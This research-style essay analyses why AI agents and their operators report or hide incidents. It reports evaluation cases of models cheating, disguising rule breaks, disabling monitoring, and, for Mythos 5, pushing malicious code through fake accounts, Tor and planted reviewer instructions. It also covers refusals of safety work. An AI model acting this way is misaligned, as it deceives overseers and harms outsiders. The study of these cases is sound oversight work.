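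Finally, operators can suppress reports themselves, as some employers do with injuries. To do this, an operator has to know the rule, control some of what reaches the overseer and expect to gain from silence. Operators could do this even if every agent reported its mistakes to them perfectly. Arbel and colleagues expect people who make or use AI agents to prefer, other things being equal, that nobody can trace the agents' actions back to them. The law can address this route more easily than the others, by requiring reports and punishing silence.

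### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, they have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

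That penalty may be small compared with what a developer would lose by reporting. Suppose a developer expects a report to cost it $5 million in investigations and lost business, and expects to lose the same amount plus the $1 million penalty if a hidden incident is discovered. By the earlier inequality, hiding pays unless the chance of discovery is at least 83%. SB 53 also includes measures meant to raise that chance. According to the National Law Review, the law bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

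The duty to report covers very few incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not have to be reported. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California took the same view. A coding agent that skips a deployment check falls far below the threshold.

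The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty falls on the model's developer, not on every company that runs an agent built on it.

SB 53 also doesn't create a public record for each model or company. It requires the report form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the form to cover the model version or the number of copies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though officials may share them with other parts of government. The state's yearly summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymized totals. This confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for companies, but it also prevents customers from using the reports to decide which agents to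 watch more closely.

The events after OpenAI's disclosure may matter more to other developers than the wording of the law. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, 2026, a day after linking its agents to the breach. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, Axios reported. California's attorney general sued it in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

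OpenAI might have faced all of this even if it had stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. Still, Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

California may soon change developers' incentives to report or hide incidents. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would make hidden incidents easier to discover, but the shutdown power would give a developer more to lose by reporting a serious one.

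## Whether AI agents hide or disclose their mistakes

An AI agent may have a reason to hide an incident without acting on it. It might report incidents only when reporting serves its goals, or its training might have disposed it to be open and report them whether or not doing so serves its goals. Anthropic aims for this kind of openness in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. When aims conflict, Anthropic asks Claude to generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight.

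An agent may also fail to notice its mistake. Its record stays clean in that case too, but changing the penalty would make no difference.

### A test of the two explanations

An experiment could test whether an agent discloses or hides its mistakes because it calculates the consequences or because it has a general disposition to do so, by varying how long a flag lasts and counting how many of its own incidents the agent reports. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment.

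Suppose experimenters give an agent 30 coding tasks in a row and show it its record before each one. In some of the first 15 tasks, a faulty tool overwrites a file, and the agent sees the damage soon afterwards. The agent could not have prevented this, so fewer reports would mean that it was hiding more incidents, not that it was being more careful. After a flag, a person must approve each of the agent's commands for a set number of tasks, and a new flag restarts the count. Auditors check 30% of tasks at random. If they find an incident the agent did not report, they add the ordinary flag and five further tasks of heavy review.

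The earlier inequality for hiding then gives these predictions for an agent that calculates and dislikes heavy review:

| Agent's situation | Heavy review added by a self-report | Hiding pays if the chance of an audit is below | Prediction with 30% audits |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Clean record, flags last one task | 1 task | 17% | Reports |
| Clean record, flags last ten tasks | 10 tasks | 67% | Hides |
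| Flagged on the previous task, flags last ten tasks | 1 task | 17% | Reports |

An agent inclined to disclose its mistakes should report them about equally often in all three situations. The last two rows are the most useful comparison because the rule is the same and only the agent's record differs. A control group of agents that never see their records would show whether seeing the record affects reporting.

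The main measure would be the share of planted incidents that the agent reports without prompting. Experimenters should also ask the agent about each incident afterwards and check whether it describes the severity correctly. To measure care, other tasks should contain incidents the agent can prevent. To measure avoidance, experimenters could count the tasks the agent declines and the times it asks for approval it doesn't need. Distinguishing a 50% reporting rate from a 60% one would take about 385 planted incidents per condition, at the usual standards of statistical significance and power.

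This version tests agents that know the rule. To test how a rule affects a model during training, experimenters could train copies of one model with rewards that follow different rules, then give all the copies the same tasks. Penalizing what a monitor sees can teach a model to reveal less to the monitor, so the experimenters would need a separate source of information about incidents that is not used in training.

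### Models with a button for reporting themselves

The closest experiment let models report their own misconduct but attached no lasting penalty to a report. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. Each model could call one tool to report to an AI monitor and another to report to a human monitor. The report form had fields for the type of misconduct, its severity, a quotation as evidence and the reason for choosing that monitor.

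The models worked through 150 cases. In 50 of them, a math or science question included a hint that could sway the model toward a suggested answer, and in another 50 the hint looked like a leaked answer. The other 50 were requests for advice that included personal details, such as the user's age, that could bias the recommendation. GPT-5 then read each session and judged whether the model had misbehaved and how seriously.

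| Instruction about the tools | Reports as a share of cases that warranted one |
|---|---:|
| Use them if you judge it necessary | About 16% |
| Use at least one | About 87% |
| Your evaluation depends on using at least one | About 147% |

The last figure exceeds 100% because the models filed more reports than there were cases to report. The extra reports mostly concerned minor cases. When the instructions required a tool call, gpt-oss-120b filed reports in about 72% of cases, although GPT-5 found misconduct in only 57%. Pressure to report thus increased the number of reports but did not improve the record much.

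Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never reported high-severity misconduct. But they also quote a report in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled a high-severity case as low severity. Their count may therefore be based on the models' own labels, in which case the monitor did receive reports of some serious incidents, but they were described as minor. The Canadian employers who reported injuries but not the lost working time distorted their records in much the same way.

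In a second version of the experiment, the models could choose an AI monitor or one of three human monitors, labeled junior, senior and lead. They mostly chose the AI or the junior monitor and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for lenient monitors. The models wrote that an AI monitor was quicker and less of a burden on people. Golchin and Wetter dismiss this explanation because the tool descriptions did not mention efficiency, but a model could know from its training that a senior person's time is expensive, so the choices fit both explanations.

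The models also differed in how often they disabled monitoring. In one condition, the first two calls to a model's chosen tool failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then disabled monitoring in 47% of runs with two monitors, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 20% to 24% of runs. The other two models did so in at most 3% of runs.

These results are evidence that the four models are not strongly disposed to be open. They are weaker evidence that the models stayed silent out of calculation, since a report led to no extra scrutiny in later tasks. Because the models are skilled at using tools, Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting to unwillingness. But a model can know how to file a report and still not notice that a hint has swayed its answer.

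### Cheating that models call allowed

Overseers who ask an agent directly don't have to rely on it to volunteer a report. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried this after hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without going outside set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any shortcut outside those limits as cheating. Five models did 475 runs each. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true shares could be higher because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some attempts.

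When AISI asked about these attempts afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge them and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Sometimes a model accurately described what it had done but said the rules allowed it. AISI notes that the model may have misunderstood the rules. If an overseer using a penalty score asked only whether the agent broke a rule, such an answer would still keep the incident off the record. The overseer would learn more by asking which systems the agent used and comparing the answer with the logs.

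The models' written reasoning does not show whether they were calculating. Often it did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The second pattern is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, but neither pattern shows that a model was protecting its record.

### What Mythos 5 concealed, and from whom

AISI saw more elaborate concealment in July 2026, when it gave seven models a hacking exercise with open internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

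In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that when a reviewer found problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again. According to AISI, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A new identity would have let it escape its bad reputation, as people do where new names are easy to get.

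The people Mythos 5 deceived, the maintainer and others reading the project's page, were outsiders. The model also used the Tor network, which disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The published accounts do not describe an attempt to hide any of this from AISI. The Tor traffic set off AISI's security alert on July 28, three days after the misconduct began. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight other runs, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer.

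Mythos 5 would therefore deceive reviewers who blocked its task. This fits the idea of a calculating agent, but the calculation concerned the current task rather than future oversight. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, which added pressure. AISI adds that Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported simulated replays of the worst run. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but when left to continue, it kept attacking in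 every sample, even after 16 edits. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the training information needed to test this. If so, a model could honestly say that agents should disclose their mistakes and still not disclose its own halfway through a task. Asking an agent what it would report would then be a poor substitute for planting incidents and seeing whether it reports them.

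Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the conclusion that would let the model carry on, a pattern they call *motivated reasoning*.

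Excuses of this kind can keep an incident out of the record even if the agent doesn't plan to hide it, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may accept them. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident at Anthropic, also involving Mythos 5, that the company's monitor would probably have missed for this reason.

Anthropic found that incident and three others by searching old transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests they had been told were simulations. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August, so any penalty for it would have come about seven months after the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts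 and found no other case as serious.

### Training that favors pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that a grader scores highly. A model trained this way may learn to do whatever it believes the grader will score highly, which would be a form of calculation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run without safety training.

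Telling a model what its grader rewards might not work, because models can distrust claims in their instructions, so Højmark and colleagues trained each version further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy was trained on documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another on documents stating the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows only its developer's wishes, and the second if it follows the grader.

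In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. Apollo Research's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
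| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. This is the clearest evidence that an AI's honesty can depend on what it expects to gain. The later version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would benefit it. An overseer who penalizes every flag equally would lead such a model to believe that honesty won't benefit it.

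The result is a limited guide to deployed agents, because OpenAI's released models go through safety training and these versions did not. But safety training may not remove the problem, because a model that follows its grader and a model with good values behave alike whenever the grader rewards good behavior. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misconduct may change only what a model believes its grader rewards.

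The penalty in these tests also applied to the task at hand. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward in the current episode. Such a model would have a reason to hide an incident if a flag lowered its score today, but not if the only consequence was closer review next week. The post argues that closely related motives are at least as plausible, so an overseer can't assume that agents will ignore a lasting penalty.

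Models have also reportedly concealed mistakes from whoever checks their answers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes a case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview in which an overly broad database query accidentally showed the model answers it was not allowed to use. The model submitted the leaked value anyway but widened its stated margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. Internal activity that Anthropic links to avoiding suspicion rose at the same time. Anthropic did not see this behavior in the final version. The case shows that a model can disguise a violation without being told to, but it does not give overseers an estimate of how often this happens.

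### Refusals that may or may not be avoidance

There is less evidence of avoidance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research.

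When an agent refuses useful work, the overseer loses as much as if the agent were avoiding a penalty. But the study tested for sabotage, not reactions to a penalty, and a model may refuse because it objects to the task or has learned to be cautious about such topics. Refusals would count as avoidance only if they became more common when the penalty for a flag was larger. The same test applies to an agent that keeps asking for approval of harmless commands, since it may be shifting responsibility onto the user or may be unsure what the user wants.

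### Whether training can make agents open

Golchin and Wetter summarize work by several groups that trained models to disclose misconduct. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess violations after finishing a task, and Li and colleagues (2026) trained them to admit hidden objectives. Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for reporting their own scheming and trained them to use it. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

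These studies show that disclosure responds to training, but they don't establish that the trained models would keep disclosing if they lost weeks of autonomy for each report. Golchin and Wetter also caution that models are still unreliable at describing their own internal states, which limits what a model can report even when it isn't hiding anything.

Newer Claude models behave better in tests like AISI's. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, they also recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

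| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---:|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
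| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement after Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they suspected their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool outputs were made up.

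If suspicion of a test explains the improvement, the old behavior could return under light review, when an agent has the least reason to think anyone is watching. A clean record also reveals little about why a model held back. Of the two models that never attempted an attack, Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A penalty score would treat them alike, although GPT-5.5 might attack an easier target.

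## Rules that make reporting cheaper than hiding

After an incident, an agent or its operator can report it and accept a certain cost, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. Reporting is the better choice if:

R ≤ u × K

This reverses the earlier inequality for hiding. R is what the agent loses by reporting an incident itself, u is again the probability of discovery, and K is again what the agent loses if it is found out. Under the simple rule in the opening example, R and K were equal, so the agent did better by staying silent unless discovery was certain. An overseer who wants more reports has to lower R, raise u or raise K.

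### A discount for self-reports

Suppose a self-report leads to four weeks of heavy review, while a hidden incident leads to 12 weeks if someone finds it. By the earlier calculation, a careful agent's operator would lose 10.3 hours in the first case and 23.2 in the second. Reporting would then lose the operator fewer hours on average than hiding if discovery is at least 45% likely.

The discount weakens deterrence very little. If discovery is 50% likely and every flag brings 12 weeks of extra oversight, the operator keeps quiet and loses an average of 11.6 hours per incident. With the discount, the operator reports and loses 10.3 hours. The loss falls by only about 11%, but the record now contains every incident instead of half of them. The discount can't be much smaller, though. If a self-report brought five weeks, the operator would lose 12.4 hours by reporting and would go back to keeping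 quiet.

If discovery is only 20% likely, as under light review in an earlier example, the penalty for a self-report can be at most 4.6 hours if reporting is to be the better choice. That allows one week of heavy review but not two. Lengthening the review for hidden incidents helps only up to a point. Even permanent heavy review amounts to a penalty of about 37 hours for this operator, because it discounts the future and expects other flags anyway. If a self-report leads to four weeks of heavy review and discovery is less than 28% likely, the operator therefore does better by hiding the incident, however long the review for hidden incidents lasts.

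### Kaplow and Shavell's argument

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the general case for such discounts. Suppose inspectors catch 60% of violations and the fine is $2.50, so a violation costs $1.50 on average. People take precautions if preventing a violation costs them less than $1.50.

The regulator now offers to accept $1.50 from anyone who reports a violation. A violator who cares only about the average cost loses nothing by accepting, and would gain if the fine were slightly lower. Violations still cost $1.50, so people take as much care as before. Inspectors no longer have to look for the violators who come forward, so they can keep a 60% chance of catching everyone else with fewer inspections. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one.

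The regulator has to penalize more people under the discounted rule, which costs money. The added expense matters less when the penalty is a period of heavy review. In the example above, the discounted rule leads to four weeks of review after every incident, while the undiscounted rule leads to 12 weeks after half of them, an average of six weeks per incident.

The same discount also works better for some agents than for others. An agent whose incidents have a 20% chance of discovery would still hide them. An agent with a 90% chance of discovery would face 10.3 hours instead of an expected 20.9, so it would have much less reason to be careful.

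### Two laboratory tests

*An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested the argument with 180 students. Each student chose how likely an accident would be, and safer choices earned less money. The computer had a 60% chance of auditing each student and fined them $2.50 if it found an accident. In some versions, students could commit in advance to reporting any accident for a smaller fine. The table gives the expected totals for all 180 students, based on their choices.

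| Fine for a self-report | Accidents | Accidents reported | Accidents fined | Audits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No option to report | 92 | – | 55 | 108 |
| $2.35 | 83 | 18 | 58 | 96 |
| $1.50 | 91 | 43 | 72 | 82 |
| $0.97 | 112 | 80 | 98 | 61 |

With a fine of $1.50, the results were close to what the theory predicted. Accidents were as frequent as before, the regulator learned of more of them, and it needed about a quarter fewer audits. Cutting the fine to $0.97 led to many more reports, but accidents rose by more than a fifth.

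Some students reported even when staying silent was cheaper, and others stayed silent when reporting was cheaper. The small drop in accidents at $2.35 may have little to do with reporting, because all the students played the version without reports first and may have changed their choices with practice.

In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012), 115 participants played a similar game, but the fine for self-reporting was higher than the expected fine for staying silent. Some participants could choose whether to report an accident. Others had to file a report after every accident and state whether they'd had one, so they could avoid the fine only by lying.

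Participants reported 10% of accidents when reporting was voluntary and 20% when it was compulsory. About half never reported an accident, and only 4% always did. Requiring a statement increased reporting, but not enough to offset a rule that rewarded silence.

An overseer could require an AI agent to end every task by stating whether it had an incident. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, requiring models to use a reporting tool produced more reports than there were cases to report. A compulsory statement avoids part of that problem because "no incident" is an acceptable answer. If the agent hides an incident, the overseer also has a specific false statement to penalize. These experiments can't show whether language models, like people, are more reluctant to lie outright than to stay silent.

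### Incidents nobody has looked for

Kaplow and Shavell's argument assumes that violators know what they have done, but a company often has to search for its own violations. For example, the oil company Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas plants, and this monitoring produced four to seven million measurements.

Searching for violations can be risky for the company because it creates documents that a court may demand and tells employees about problems they might reveal. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) therefore treats the decision to look for a violation separately from the decision to fix it.

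The operator of an AI agent faces the same choice about reading the agent's logs. Under the discounted rule with a 50% chance of discovery, reporting an incident saves the operator about 1.2 hours over staying silent. If the agent has a 5% chance of an incident each week, an operator that cares only about the penalty would spend less than four minutes a week looking for one, or up to 35 minutes if self-reports carried no penalty.

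A discount large enough to pay for the search weakens deterrence more. In another version of their experiment, Murphy and Stranlund charged students $0.20 to find out whether they'd had an accident. The fine for a self-report had to be $0.97 instead of $1.50 to leave students indifferent between searching and not searching. Expected accidents rose from 92 to 99, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

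Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated. Suppose an operator's own log search raises the chance that the overseer discovers an incident from 20% to 50%, because the search leaves a trail. If the penalty for a discovered incident is normally 23.2 hours, the overseer could reduce it to 9.3 hours for operators that searched. The expected penalty would be 4.6 hours either way, so searching would not leave the operator worse off. The overseer would need to verify that the search was genuine, and an operator that wants the lower penalty could search only where it expects to find nothing.

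### What the EPA's discount brought in

The EPA has offered a discount of this kind since 1995. One part of a fine reflects how serious the violation was, and the other takes back the money the firm saved by committing it. The agency waives the first part if the firm finds the violation through regular self-audits, reports it within 21 days, fixes it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. A firm that finds the violation some other way gets 75% off that part. The offer excludes repeated violations and those that caused or could cause serious harm.

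By October 1999, about 670 organizations had reported actual or possible violations to the EPA, at more than 2,700 sites. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared these cases with the ones the EPA found itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but 17% of the others. The average fine before any discount was $5,674 for self-reported violations, $17,800 in cases the EPA handled internally, and $527,236 in cases it took to court.

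In one EPA newsletter, 511 of the 600 self-reported violations were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The EPA waived $2.38 million in penalties but still made GTE pay the $52,264 it had saved by not complying.

The design of the discount may explain this pattern. If the EPA waives a share x of the fine, reporting is cheaper on average than hiding when x is greater than the chance of going undetected. For GTE, x was about 98%, so reporting was cheaper unless the chance of detection was below roughly 2%. A factory that saved a lot by not replacing a filter would get a much smaller share waived. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation properly because the data rarely separated the two parts of the fine.

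They also speculate that some firms reported minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. Boston College's *Is Voluntary Disclosure a Signal of Effective Self-Policing?* describes research finding that regulators treated a voluntary report as a sign that the firm was policing itself well. If so, a firm hiding a major violation could gain by reporting a minor one. Overseers of AI agents therefore should not check an agent's database commands less closely because it reported a dozen formatting errors.

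### Amnesty and forgiveness

A full amnesty removes the penalty for self-reported incidents. This makes reporting attractive at any probability of discovery, but the penalty also gave the operator a reason to prevent incidents. Suppose 15 minutes of extra testing each week would cut the agent's weekly chance of an incident from 5% to 2%. If the operator loses 10.3 hours per incident, the testing saves about 19 minutes a week on average and is worthwhile. Under a full amnesty it saves nothing, unless the operator also bears some of the damage.

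Amnesty can make deliberate violations profitable. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a firm that knows the EPA checks its smokestack every December. The firm switches off its filter in January, "discovers" the problem in November and reports it, keeping the money it saved. The EPA therefore does not waive the part of the fine that takes back a firm's savings. The equivalent for the coding agent that skipped a deployment check is to undo the deployment and run the check, so that the agent gains no time by skipping it and confessing.

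US states tried both limited and broad protection for firms that audited themselves. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity, and laws that kept self-audit documents confidential, tended to reduce toxic pollution and government inspections. Sweeping immunity increased both. They attribute this to firms having less reason to prevent pollution. States chose their own laws, so other differences between states could explain some of these results.

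A milder option is to forgive only minor incidents. This saves reviewers' time and removes the reason to hide trivial mistakes, but it also gives the agent a reason to understate damage or to report one large incident as several small ones. Suppose the rule ignores any incident that takes less than an hour to repair, and an agent overwrites 12 files that each take ten minutes to restore. The repair takes two hours in total, so the damage counts if it is reported as one incident but not if it is reported as 12. The overseer can add up incidents that share a cause, but then someone has to decide which ones do.

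The overseer could instead forgive one self-reported incident every 12 weeks. Using this pass in the first week loses the operator a little over four hours on average, because there is a 43% chance that a careful agent will need it again before it renews. In the last week, an unused pass is about to expire, so the agent's first reported incident loses the operator no time and the incentive to be careful disappears.

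### Memory, checks and the penalty for hiding

Shortening the memory for every flag lowers both R and K. If the two are equal, hiding is still better for the operator at any discovery probability below 100%, although the operator gains less from it and would put less effort into it. A shorter memory changes the choice between hiding and reporting only if some other penalty for hiding stays in place.

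Suppose that penalty is worth 10 hours. With a 12-week memory, an agent does better by reporting than by hiding if discovery is at least 70% likely. That threshold falls to 51% with a four-week memory and 23% with a one-week memory. But a shorter memory weakens deterrence, and if the overseer also deletes the old flags, it becomes harder to tell which agents are careless. The overseer can avoid the second problem by keeping the long record but attaching milder consequences to it.

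Audits can raise the chance of discovering a hidden incident without changing any penalty. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of unreported incidents, and a reviewer independently reads one in twenty of the agent's actions. Together they find 43%, just short of the 45% needed in the first example. Reading one action in ten raises this to 46%. If the agent takes 200 actions a week and each takes two minutes to read, the reviewer spends an extra 20 minutes a week.

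The overseer can do better by looking where hidden incidents leave traces, such as deleted log lines, files restored from a backup or commands that switched off a check. An agent may learn which traces the overseer looks for, so some inspections should remain random, as with the inspection floor described earlier.

Audits also have to continue after they stop turning up hidden incidents. If every agent reports its incidents, auditors will find few hidden ones, but cutting the audits to save money would make hidden incidents less likely to be discovered, and agents would again benefit from hiding them. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the EPA's policy, likewise concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but can't eliminate them, because the threat has to remain credible.

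The other way to make reporting the better choice is to penalize hiding more heavily than the incident itself. If this works, the overseer rarely has to impose the penalty. But an agent may fail to report an incident because it never noticed it. If the overseer treats every unreported incident as hidden, it punishes honest agents for what they missed. If it requires proof that the agent or operator knew, operators have a reason not to look for incidents. A compromise is to give unreported incidents the ordinary undiscounted penalty and reserve harsher penalties for clear evidence of concealment, such as an edited log.

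### Reports that pilots send to NASA

US aviation separates the people who collect reports from the people who punish. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a reporting program for pilots and other aviation workers in 1975, after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that the program made no progress at first. Most aviation organizations opposed it, and the aviation community thought the FAA had mishandled an earlier cooperative study of near collisions.

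The FAA then brought in NASA as an "honest broker" to receive the reports. NASA calls the reporter if it needs more detail and removes anything that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

A pilot who reports also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

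- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Filing a report has almost no downside for the pilot, and it reduces the penalty if the FAA finds out about the mistake anyway. A pilot who is unsure whether a mistake counted as a violation therefore has good reason to file.

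If the FAA makes a finding against a pilot, the pilot cannot use the waiver again for five years, even if the first violation went unpunished. Pilots therefore still have a reason to be careful, mainly about violations the FAA is likely to discover.

The original waiver was broader, in that one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident, not just the person who filed it. In 1979, the head of the FAA proposed ending what he called "blanket immunity" because it interfered with enforcement. Pilots' groups objected strongly, and he settled for a compromise.

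The FAA lists accidents and crimes as exceptions to the program's confidentiality. NASA forwards reports of them to the relevant agencies with the reporter's identity attached, so the program is best at collecting near misses and small errors. Other rules require people to report accidents, which are also much harder to hide.

Reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Rosenkrans (2012) describes in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* a later program under which air traffic controllers also filed far more voluntary reports than before. These figures show that many people will report under such terms, but not what share of incidents they report, or how much of the increase came from the waiver rather than from confidentiality, more flights or growing familiarity with the program.

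The reports led to repairs. Eisenbraun mentions an airport that resurfaced a runway after a report that it was dangerously slick when wet. A 1979 evaluation found that people in aviation saw clear safety benefits but that the FAA's own responses were mostly negative.

AI operators could send reports to a similar outside body, which would warn others about a faulty tool or a common failure without naming the company. However, the overseer couldn't use those reports to tell careful agents from careless ones, so the arrangement suits near misses better than incidents that should affect an agent's oversight level.

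### Trivial and invented reports

An AI agent can write reports far faster than a pilot can, so the credit for reporting needs a limit. A self-report should always lower the agent's score, even if only slightly. If it raised the score, the agent could gain by inventing incidents, or by causing small ones and reporting them.

A small penalty doesn't prevent decoy reports. An agent might admit to a minor incident to make its other work look honest, or describe a serious incident as minor, as one model did in Golchin and Wetter's tests. The overseer can therefore give credit only for what a report discloses. If an agent reports deleting one file and an audit finds that it deleted 50, the other 49 count as unreported. Combining reports that share a cause also prevents an agent from flooding reviewers with dozens of versions of the same mistake.

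### Keeping reports out of the training reward

The problem is harder in training because the penalty changes the model itself. In the earlier example, training favored silence because staying silent reduced reward by only 0.2 points on average, while self-reporting reduced it by one point.

The developer could apply Kaplow and Shavell's solution and subtract only 0.2 points for a self-report. But if the model learns to evade the monitor and the detection rate falls from 20% to 10%, the expected penalty for silence falls to 0.1 points and training favors silence again.

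A more robust option is to leave self-reports out of the reward. The developer would subtract a point whenever the monitor detects an incident, whether or not the model reported it. Reporting and silence would then carry the same average penalty at any detection rate, and the model would still have an incentive to avoid incidents. This works only if the monitor has no access to the self-reports. If reports helped it detect incidents, reporting would again carry a higher average penalty than silence.

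This makes the reward neutral, so it does not teach the model to report. Developers could train honest reporting separately, as in the confession training described earlier, by planting incidents and rewarding the model for describing them accurately. They would also have to reward it for correctly stating that nothing happened, or it would learn to report an incident every time.

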